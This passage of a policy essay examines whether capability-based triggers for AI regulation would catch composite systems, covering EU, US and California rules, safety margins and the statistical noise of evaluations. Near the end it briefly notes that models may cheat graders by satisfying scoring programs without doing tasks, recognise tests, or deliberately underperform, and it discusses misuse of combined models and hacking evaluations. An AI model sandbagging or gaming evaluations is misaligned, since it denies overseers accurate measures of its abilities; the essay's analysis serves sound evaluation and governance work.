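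The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to be based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and to cover relatively few models. Both aims can be met only while few models have the dangerous capabilities. Once many do, the agency would have to either regulate them all or raise the threshold above the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Congress would need to say which it prefers, because this is a political choice that benchmarks can't settle.

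### Pass marks left to officials

Under European law, the Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk without requiring a minimum score, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which are the model's parameters, training data, training compute, input and output types, benchmark and evaluation results, reach in the European market, and number of registered end users. The annex gives them no weights. The only number it sets is for market impact, which it presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

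The criterion on evaluations includes the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The European Commission says in its answers to questions about AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation. Officials could therefore consider how a model performs inside a scaffold, potentially across a much wider range of setups than the calculation by Hobbhahn and colleagues covers. The annex does not specify whether the tools include those that customers might add or only those the developer supplies.

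The Commission can designate only models under this rule. The AI Act separately defines a general-purpose AI system as a system based on a general-purpose AI model, and the Commission regards most agents as systems. If a software firm built a dangerous agent on another company's model, the Commission could designate the model, but the extra duties would fall on the model's provider, not on the software firm.

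A designation is hard to predict but easier to adapt than a fixed threshold. Under *Article 52*, the European Commission may update the criteria without a new act of Parliament. A provider can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, lists the power to designate smaller models directly as one difference between the EU's rules and American state bills.

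The US federal government has also begun to define models by capability, though only in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that this prompted the White House to consider reviewing such models before release. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

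Developers may ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

The order has most of the parts of a capability trigger, but the public can't see the most important ones. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and in October Conner listed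 which models it covers as an unanswered question. The order mentions only models. Without the testing rules, outsiders can't tell whether evaluators test a model with almost no scaffold or with the strongest one they can build, so they can't judge how far the framework accounts for composite systems.

Developers can't tune a model to stay just below a threshold they don't know, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check, and proposes independent assessors. A secret threshold is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, where a company can ask whether its model is covered. It would be harder to defend in a law with penalties, because a company could break the law with no way of knowing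 that it applied.

### Triggers that apply to systems

Two proposals apply to AI systems. In *Beyond Compute*, Watson suggests an index with 13 components, including training compute, autonomy, deceptiveness and the use of scaffolds and tools. An assessor rates a system on each component, for example from 0 to 10, multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds the results. Autonomy and emergent capabilities have the largest weights, at 11 per cent each. Training compute counts for 7 per cent, inference compute for 9 per cent, and scaffolding and tool use for 4 per cent.

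The index includes a rating for scaffolding but gives it little direct weight. Raising that rating from 2 to 10 adds only 0.32 points to a total out of 10. A good scaffold would probably raise the ratings for autonomy and capability as well, so its full effect could be larger, but how much larger would depend on the assessor. The index also mixes measured abilities with facts about how developers built or released the system, such as its number of parameters and whether its code is public. One component is alignment with human values, but Watson does not explain whether better alignment should raise or lower the total. The index describes systems but is not yet a trigger, because it has no threshold score and attaches no duties to any score.

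A proposed California ballot initiative goes much further. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) would create a state commission to set a "Frontier Capability Threshold" by regulation. The commission would have seven appointed members with expertise in fields such as AI safety and the economics of technological change, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which reviews initiatives for the state. The threshold would be the level at which AI systems pose a material risk of certain harms, including job losses, physical danger, loss of human control, threats to democracy and dangerous concentrations of power. Companies would also have to meet tests of size and of research activity in California.

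The commission would have to use objective, measurable criteria and publish its benchmarks, methods and threshold values before applying them to any company. It would review the threshold at least once a year, and within 90 days if systems moved materially beyond the capabilities it had considered. Companies could challenge the threshold in court, including for failing to give fair notice of which systems it covered. In these respects the initiative is almost the opposite of the federal framework. Yet the commission could choose training compute or the number of parameters as its criterion, so its capability threshold could in practice be a compute trigger.

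Until the commission adopted its own definition, and for no more than 150 days after it began work, the initiative would apply an interim threshold. A system would meet it in any one of three ways:

- training compute above 10^26 operations;
- passing scores on professional examinations in at least three of five fields, namely law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis;
- a demonstrated capacity to work on complex, multi-step tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention.

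These rules give actual numbers, but they are incomplete as capability tests. The examination rule does not specify whether a system may consult a law library or search the web while it answers, which could determine whether it passes. Passing the bar examination is also better evidence that a system could replace some legal work than that it could cause physical harm. The 48-hour rule does not specify any tasks or a success rate. It might therefore cover a poor scaffold that retries a failing program for 48 hours, yet breaking into a bank in an hour would not by itself meet the rule.

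For companies already covered, the initiative has a second trigger, which fires when a system's capabilities expand. Under the interim rules, one such expansion is an improvement of at least 20 per cent on any of four named benchmarks or their official successors. A system that already scores above about 83 per cent on a benchmark can't improve by that much, whether the 20 per cent means percentage points or a share of the old score. But some changes that need no new model would also count as expansions, including letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human check and enabling it to modify itself.

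Whether the initiative covers a composite system depends on how it defines control. A system is a "covered AI system" only if a company has "exclusive operational control" of it, including control over the model's parameters. A company that trained five models and linked them could have that control. A company that rented another company's model and built a powerful scaffold around it would not, so its product would not be covered, however high it scored. The initiative also exempts systems whose parameters are public under an open licence, although a company would have to assess the risks before releasing them.

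## Which composite systems a capability trigger would catch

Supporters of capability triggers expect them to cover composite systems that compute triggers miss. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dangerous capability belongs to the whole system, not to any one model inside it.
2. Tests can measure what the whole system can do.
3. The law will have someone test that system.
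4. A dangerous system will therefore reach the pass mark and set off the trigger.

Critics of compute triggers have mostly argued about where capability lies, and they are largely right. But how many systems a law catches depends more on whether the law requires anyone to test them.

### Capability in the whole system

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. They argue that these systems' capabilities and risks come increasingly from the scaffold and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the models. Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training*, holding that capability lies in the scaffold as much as in the model. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24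 in a system that samples many answers or reasons for longer. That would be a compute-equivalent gain of 100, far above most that Davidson and colleagues estimated, so it is better read as a possibility than as a typical case.

The coverage argument holds if some systems reach the pass mark even though none of their models would reach it in the test the law prescribes. This can happen when a product has a better scaffold or a larger budget than the evaluators used, even if the scaffold matters less than the model.

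The number of such systems therefore depends partly on how good the model-level tests are. As evaluators test models in setups closer to those that products use, system-level tests will reveal less that the model-level tests missed.

### Measuring a whole system

For many tasks, evaluators don't need to know how a system works inside. In a network-intrusion exercise, they give the system a target and check whether it gets in. They can do this equally well whether the system contains one model or five.

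Developers already vary the setup when they test their own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation practices reported by eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with the standards in European rules. These practices include flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Testing another company's finished product is harder, because the evaluator needs access to its tools and memory and a safe copy of whatever the product acts on. An evaluator can overcome these practical obstacles with the builder's cooperation.

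Ball and Ramakrishnan think it will be difficult to write a trigger that refers directly to dangerous properties while experts still disagree about what those properties are and how to measure them. Their main example is deception, where researchers dispute whether laboratory experiments predict how models will behave in ordinary use. Hacking is an easier case because an intrusion either succeeds or fails. A drafter could therefore write a usable trigger for hacking some years before one for deception.

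They also argue that much of the value of frontier regulation comes from gathering evidence before dangerous properties appear. A trigger that fires only after a test has shown the danger can't provide that evidence by itself, because someone must already be testing.

### Getting the system tested

Developers already have the figure that a compute trigger relies on, but a capability trigger relies on a test result that most small companies building agents have no reason to produce. If the duty to test applies only after a system meets the trigger, the trigger will never catch a system that nobody has chosen to test. The law therefore needs a separate rule on who must test which systems, and that rule can't depend on the test result.

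A simple calculation shows how much this rule matters. If the law has a share t of all dangerous composite systems tested, and the tests correctly identify a share d of those, then

share caught = t × d

If there were 100 dangerous systems, and evaluators tested 20 and correctly identified 90 per cent of those, the law would catch 18. Perfect tests would raise the number to 20, while testing 40 systems with the same imperfect tests would raise it to 36. These numbers are invented, but a low rate of testing is realistic because current rules rarely require anyone to test a composite system.

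Europe's most detailed testing rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk and, according to one of its recitals, "not AI systems". Those providers must consider the software that others may build around their models, but firms that build that software have no duties under the chapter.

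The voluntary US federal framework doesn't require such tests either, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the executive order behind it doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". So a firm that builds an agent on a rented model has no duty to check whether the agent has these capabilities, and no public definition to use if it does check.

Congress may make testing mandatory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under discussion in early December: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a regime would not rely on volunteers, but if it covers only models,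 an agent that another firm builds on an approved model could still go untested.

### Four systems under three triggers

A capability trigger is much more useful for some kinds of composite system than for others. The table below compares four kinds, assuming that each system, as built, would reach the pass mark. The compute trigger is the kind now in law. The model-level capability trigger would require every developer to test its models with a competent scaffold before release. The system-level capability trigger would require anyone who offers a composite system to others to have it tested in the form users will receive.

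| System | Compute trigger | Model-level capability trigger | System-level capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own agent product | Fires if the model is above the compute threshold | Very likely fires, because the developer can test the model with the product's scaffold | Fires, with the developer as duty holder |
| Another company's agent built on one strong model | Fires only for the model's developer, and only if the model is above the threshold | Fires only for the model's developer, if the tests used a comparable scaffold or allowed for later gains | Fires, with the agent's builder as duty holder |
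| An ensemble of open models, each below every line | Does not fire | Does not fire | Fires if an identifiable company offers the ensemble to others |
| A system that a user assembles for a single task | Fires only for the developer of a component above the threshold | Fires only for the developer of a component that reaches the pass mark | Does not fire, because nobody offers the system to others or tests it |

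Ansari distinguishes four roles that explain most of these differences. The developer trains the model, the deployer runs it for others, the end user gives it tasks, and a fine-tuner or scaffold-builder adapts it or builds software around it. A company that fills every role except end user has the information and access to test the whole system. The more people share the roles, the harder it is for any of them to test it.

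The easiest case is a developer that sells a coding agent built on its own model. The developer knows the scaffold and can use it in the model-level test, so testing the product separately should reveal little new. The compute trigger may still miss the agent, as it would if the agent ran on one of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations. This case is a reason to prefer capability triggers to compute triggers, but not to prefer system-level tests to model-level ones.

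When a company builds an agent on another company's strong model, a good model-level test may identify the model as dangerous, but the duties then fall on the model's developer, who may never have seen the agent. European law would seldom make the agent's builder a provider, although the one-third rule for modifications is only a rule of thumb. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the core test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that reading, fine-tuning that used little compute but greatly improved a model's hacking skills might count, but a scaffold probably would not.

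A system-level trigger would give the agent's builder duties of its own. The builder can change the product, limit its tools or refuse a customer, none of which the model's developer can easily do. So the system-level trigger could help reduce the danger even when the model-level test has already detected it.

Of the four systems, the ensemble of open models is the one that only a system-level trigger can catch. A start-up might download five models and sell access to an agent that divides work among them. The models' developers would have no duties, and the start-up would have trained nothing, but a rule requiring the start-up to test its product would apply. If the start-up instead published its control software for people to run at home, each user would assemble the system and nobody would offer a finished one.

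A person who links two rented models, a downloaded one and a few scripts is the scaffold-builder, deployer and end user at once. The system may exist for only a few hours, and someone planning a crime with it won't submit it for testing. Other ways of controlling AI in use have similar limits. Ansari examined twenty such mechanisms and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but this finding assumes a cooperative deployer and users of low or medium capability.

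Replacing a compute trigger with a capability trigger could even reduce coverage. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to explore capability-based thresholds, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They worried that the compute threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and wanted the duties to apply only to the most advanced ones. A threshold designed for that purpose would exclude more of the weaker models, including any that someone might later combine into a composite system.

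### Covering later scaffolds with a safety margin

A law can cover some composite systems without testing them. Evaluators test the model with the best scaffold they can reasonably build, then add a safety margin for the improvements that others are likely to make later. If s is the tested score, g the expected later gain and m the pass mark, the trigger fires when

s + g ≥ m

Suppose the pass mark is 50 per cent of a set of intrusion exercises and a model scores 42 per cent. Without a margin, the trigger does not fire. If evaluators add a margin of 10 percentage points for the better scaffolds they expect over the next year, the adjusted score is 52 per cent and the trigger fires. Lowering the pass mark to 40 per cent would have the same effect. If another company later builds an agent on the model that would score 52 per cent, the model's developer already has duties, even though nobody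 has tested the agent.

The European Commission's Code of Practice contains most of the pieces of this method. Providers define risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities and apply a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the assessment and for capabilities the evaluators may have failed to bring out. The Code doesn't set the margin's size and requires only that it be appropriate to the risk. The tiers determine what a provider must do once the law covers its model, so they are not triggers, but a legislator could build the same calculation into a trigger.

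The method depends on how hard evaluators try. Under the Code, providers must match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools the model will probably be used with. These include scaffolds and tools that others already use with similar models, if the provider knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. In the example, a developer that used only a basic scaffold might have measured 30 per cent instead of 42. Even with the margin, the adjusted score would be 40 per cent and the trigger would not fire.

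Evaluators also cannot know the later gain in advance. A second model that scores 36 per cent has an adjusted score of 46 per cent and stays below the mark. If a new scaffold then adds 15 points instead of 10, the system scores 51 per cent and the trigger misses it. The adjustment can also be too large. If scaffolds add only 3 points to the model that scored 42 per cent, no system built on it reaches 50 per cent, but its developer still has extra duties that the pass mark was not meant to impose.

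Retesting corrects some of these errors. Under the Code, a provider must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. For the model that scored 36 per cent, one condition might be a public scaffold that adds at least 14 points. The provider must update its report if such a condition occurs, or if the model's tools, inference compute or uses in other systems change materially. It must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can learn about new scaffolds from software repositories, public forums and leaderboards, which the Code mentions as places to watch. It may not learn about a powerful scaffold that a company keeps private.

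Evaluators also have to avoid counting the same weakness twice. If they add 5 points because their own scaffold may have been poor, and 10 points because someone will later build a better one, the two amounts overlap, so a total margin of 15 points would be too large. A sensible margin would be based on how much earlier models gained on the same kind of task after their release, and would be wider where those gains varied more.

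The method has a large practical advantage for agents built on one strong model, because one developer's test of that model covers many products whose builders may be small, foreign or unknown to the regulator. It is less exact than testing each product, but it can start before the products exist.

### Ensembles of weaker models

The safety margin works poorly for ensembles because each model may score low on its own, and the gain comes from the combination. Take a task with two steps. One model completes the first step 90 per cent of the time and the second step 10 per cent of the time, while another model has the opposite strengths. If success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the other, each model alone completes the whole task in

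0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

or 9 per cent of attempts. Software that gives each step to the better model completes it in

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

or 81 per cent. With a pass mark of 50 per cent and a margin of 10 points, both models have an adjusted score of 19 per cent, far below the mark. The law would need a margin of 41 points to catch either of them. That would lower the effective pass mark to 9 per cent and cover a great many models that nobody will ever put into a dangerous ensemble.

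The benchmark scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues collected suggest that real general-purpose models are seldom so lopsided, and two models with similar strengths gain less from working together. If one model completed the first step 70 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent, and the other model did the reverse, each alone would score 35 per cent and the pair 49 per cent. That 14-point gain is not much larger than a margin a legislator might choose for scaffolds. Specialised models could differ more, for example when one is good at reading program code and another at searching images.

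No single developer can predict these gains either, because the developer of one open model doesn't know which other models will be available next year or who will combine them. The Code lists access to and interactions with other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk. But only providers of models already classified as posing systemic risk have to consider that list, and an ensemble of weaker models may have no such provider.

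Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. They count as safe both models that refuse harmful requests and models too weak to fulfil them, but a capability trigger treats these two kinds differently. Under the Code, evaluators get access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. A strong model that normally refuses would then score high and could set off the trigger on its own. The finding is therefore better evidence against relying on one model's refusals than against model-level capability triggers.

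The developer of the strong model may respond to the trigger with safeguards that work well when people use that model alone, but the combination may still be open to misuse. To prevent this, a legislator would have to require the developer's risk assessment to consider other available models.

Later work has relied more on argument than on measurement. Watson argues that it is hard to predict what agents can do together from what each can do alone. Ansari lists larger ensembles, repeated sampling and longer reasoning as ways to get more from a model through inference compute. Neither tests whether models that are each far below a dangerous level of capability can reach that level together.

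### Whether catching the strongest component is enough

Some of this evidence supports a simpler policy of regulating only the strongest component. If a composite system's capability comes mainly from that component, a law that catches it doesn't need to address the combination. Let b be the score of the best single component, given a good scaffold and the whole system's budget, and let c be the score of the composite system. The objection to regulating the combination is then that c − b is small. Where the difference is smaller than the safety margin, a model-level test of the best component is enough to detect the danger.

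Two earlier results favour the objection. Li and colleagues got better chat replies from the best model alone than from a mixture of models. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, newer models got much further than older ones with the same token budget. For an agent built on one leading model, c − b is zero by definition if evaluators have an equally good scaffold.

Jones and colleagues provide mixed evidence. Misuse generally succeeded more often with a better strong model, as the objection would predict, but it also tended to succeed more often with a better weak one, so the strongest component was not all that mattered. But they measured successful misuse, which depends on whether a model will carry out a request as well as whether it can. The weaker model may have carried out requests that the stronger one would have refused, so their result doesn't establish that the combination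 was much more capable than a strong model without safeguards. The stronger models were also among the best of their time, so the experiment is a poor guide to ensembles made only of weak models.

The objection could fail for those ensembles. Every ensemble has a strongest component, but in the two-step example that component scores 9 per cent, too low for any reasonable threshold to catch. The objection holds in practice only if weak models rarely gain that much from one another. Experiments on chat replies suggest that they rarely do, but they might do so more often on long tasks whose steps need different skills.

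Even where the objection is right about detection, the component's developer may be unable to act on the danger. A developer that rents out its strongest model can watch how customers use it and cut off an account, but one that has published the model's parameters can't recall the copies or see which scaffolds people attach to them. A trigger on the component would then correctly identify a dangerous model but give duties to a company that no longer controls it, and none to the firm selling the finished agent.

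## Whether the measurements are stable enough to carry legal duties

A capability trigger bases legal duties on a test score, which is only an estimate of what a system can do. The score comes from a limited number of tasks that the system attempted once or a few times, in setups that someone chose. Part of the error is random and shrinks as evaluators run more tests. The rest is systematic, and more testing doesn't remove it. For example, a weak scaffold consistently lowers the score, and a lenient grader consistently raises it.

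### Chance and the pass mark

Suppose a system can complete 45 per cent of the hacking tasks that concern a legislator, and the pass mark is 50 per cent. The law should leave this system alone. Evaluators draw 100 independent tasks and run each once. On average the system succeeds at 45, with a standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, of

√(100 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 5.0

A score of 50 is only one standard deviation above the average, and the binomial distribution puts the chance of 50 or more successes at about 18 per cent. With 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 1.6 percentage points and the chance of a wrong trigger to about 0.1 per cent. The 100-task test would also miss a system with a true rate of 55 per cent about 13 per cent of the time.

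Evaluators need many more tasks as a system's true success rate approaches the threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, keeping the chance of a false trigger to 5 per cent takes roughly 300 tasks for a system whose true rate is 45 per cent and 1,700 for one at 48 per cent. A system exactly at the threshold will set off the trigger about half the time, however many tasks evaluators use.

Real tasks are rarely independent. The suite described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) has about 230 tasks from only about 80 families of similar problems. If 100 tasks fall into 20 groups of five, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 33 independent tasks. The chance of a wrong trigger then rises from 18 per cent to roughly 30 per cent.

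Running the same tasks again helps less than one might expect. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the differences between tasks from the luck of each attempt. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

B/n + W/(n × k)

where B measures how much the system's chance of success differs from task to task, and W is the average variance due to luck within a task. Extra attempts reduce only the second term.

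METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, the success rate measured from one attempt at each of 100 tasks of this length would have a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Six attempts at each task would lower the error only to 4.2 points, while one attempt at each of 600 different tasks would lower it to 2.0.

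### How much scores vary between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of repeated runs. It covers ten runs of the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified for each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting, or 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the combination, the best and worst scores from the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was usually about 1.5 points.

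Results still varied between runs when the models always chose the most probable next token, because small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change some choices. In one case, two runs of the same model were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and broke the program, while the second searched more widely and fixed the bug.

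These figures understate the error because every run used the same 500 tasks. For a system that scores around 34 per cent, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, but it would be about 2.1 points if each run used a new sample of 500 independent tasks.

Averages are also steadier than individual results. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 across the runs. A threshold based on an average score is therefore safer than one based on a single task.

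Tests of dangerous capabilities often check whether a system can complete a single task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's latest tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack in 3 of 10. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. If a rule were triggered by at least one complete intrusion in ten attempts, a system that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would trigger it in about 40 per cent of tests.

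Government institutes from several countries studied the same problem in a joint exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on about half of 79 basic hacking tasks, two unnamed models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, as expected from the variance formula. There is much less published evidence of this kind on hacking than on ordinary programming.

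A drafter also has to decide how to score an agent that solves a task on some attempts and fails on others. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 per cent on all five. If the trigger were set at 50 per cent, only the second figure would reach it. Counting tasks solved at least once suits crimes that an attacker can easily retry, such as probing a website for flaws, better than an attack where one failure alerts the victim.

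### Choice of tasks, leaks and tests that become too easy

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate was about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI points out that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." This uncertainty would matter if a legislator used the time horizon as a legal threshold, which might be tempting because hours are easier to understand than benchmark scores.

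The interval is so wide because the suite had too few tasks that the model couldn't solve, so METR could barely set an upper limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that only 19 software tasks in the suite would take a human more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

AISI has the same difficulty measuring hacking ability. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Such a test can still show that a system is above a fixed pass mark, but not by how much. It also can't support a pass mark set at 40-hour tasks or one meant to rise with the best models.

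A few tasks can change the result substantially. METR has published about 15 per cent of its suite, and a model may have seen those tasks or their solutions during training. When METR removed the published tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, to just over seven hours, while most models' estimates changed by no more than a tenth. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate because the model is generally good at that kind of work. However, a regulator who saw only the scores could not have ruled out leaked answers, which would produce a similar pattern.

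The estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its own calculation, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In a separate check, it counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, they made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 9. Companies and regulators could hardly be expected to accept a legal test in which a model can score lower by solving more tasks or higher by failing easy ones.

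### Scaffolds, budgets and graders

Different evaluators can get quite different scores from the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The model scored 45.9 per cent with a standardised scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. If a legal duty applied from 50 per cent, the choice of scaffold would have decided whether the model was covered.

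Larger differences are common. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison, found that a Claude Opus model solved 56 per cent of mid-level tasks for a general assistant with the worst scaffold and 84 per cent with the best. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's scores with different scaffolds typically spanned 15.6 points. Even when a team later resubmitted the same model with a scaffold of the same name, the scores typically spanned 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, three such submissions solved 40, 55 and 63 per cent of the 500 tasks, so the scaffold had evidently changed while keeping its name.

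These differences cause much less trouble when the law covers a finished product. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed almost 31,000 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things compared. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. Adding tasks can't close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

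V/(V + I/a)

where V is the variance between models, I is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and a is the number of scaffolds tested. If V and I are equal, two scaffolds limit reliability to 0.67 and eight to 0.89.

System-level triggers have a real advantage here because the product comes with its own scaffold, so evaluators don't have to guess which one matters. But Hardy and colleagues measured how well tests rank systems, and whether a trigger fires depends on absolute scores. If a benchmark scored every system ten points too high, the ranking would still be correct, but the trigger would fire for some products that are actually below the threshold.

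The token budget can matter as much as the scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On a medical benchmark, an even larger increase in the budget added almost nothing. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so the evaluators had not found any model's maximum performance on those tasks.

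On hacking tasks, a larger token budget can make the result several times higher. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate from about 2 hours to 14. AISI still uses the smaller budget for comparisons over time, because without a cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. A trigger meant to find dangerous systems needs the larger budget and therefore harder tasks.

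Some evidence suggests that setups matter less. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect on success, and that tokens beyond the first million helped little. Both models could work around a missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line, so removing one limited them less than it might appear. The two models may also have used large token budgets poorly, since AISI finds that newer models gain much more from them. A budget rule written for one generation of models could therefore be too tight for the next.

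Grading adds another systematic error. If an automated grader counts 10 per cent of failures as successes, the system with a true success rate of 45 per cent appears to succeed 50.5 per cent of the time. It then sets off the trigger in 58 per cent of 100-task tests and 84 per cent of 10,000-task tests, so the larger test makes a false trigger more likely. Evaluators can limit this error by checking the grader against human judgements. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical framework for doing so. METR also has people review runs in which a model may have cheated, for example by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform, in which case even a well-run test gives too low a score.

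### Searching for the best setup

Composite systems make these errors worse because there are so many ways to put one together. An evaluator with five models, three scaffolds and four token budgets has 60 setups to choose from before combining any of the models. If a trigger uses the highest score across all allowed setups, evaluators have an incentive to try as many as possible. One company's own safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also encourages this by telling evaluators to use several agents together, optimise the prompts and connect whatever tools get the most out of the model.

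Suppose that evaluators try ten setups, each with a true success rate of 45 per cent, on 100 tasks each. Every test has an 18 per cent chance of reaching the pass mark by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.183)^10 ≈ 0.87

The best of the ten scores will average nearly 53 per cent, even though no setup has a true score above 45 per cent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns programmers not to make the same mistake by picking the best of several runs after seeing the results.

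The true chance of a wrong trigger is usually lower, somewhere between 18 and 87 per cent, because setups that share a model and a set of tasks tend to succeed and fail together. Some setups are also better than others, which is the reason for searching among them. But a best score of 53 per cent doesn't show how much came from a better scaffold and how much from luck.

Searching too little causes the opposite error, and a large test can hide it. If a system would reach 55 per cent with a good scaffold, but evaluators measure 35 per cent on 1,000 tasks with a basic one, their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 32 to 38 per cent. The interval is narrow because the test is large, but it describes only performance with the basic scaffold and excludes the relevant figure of 55 per cent.

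This has already happened in a milder form. AISI found that no model could complete the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it, and repeating the test at that budget would have strengthened that conclusion. For a law about catastrophic risk, a missed trigger is probably a more serious error than a false one, because nobody has as strong a reason to dispute it as a company has to dispute a false trigger.

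### Remedies and their price

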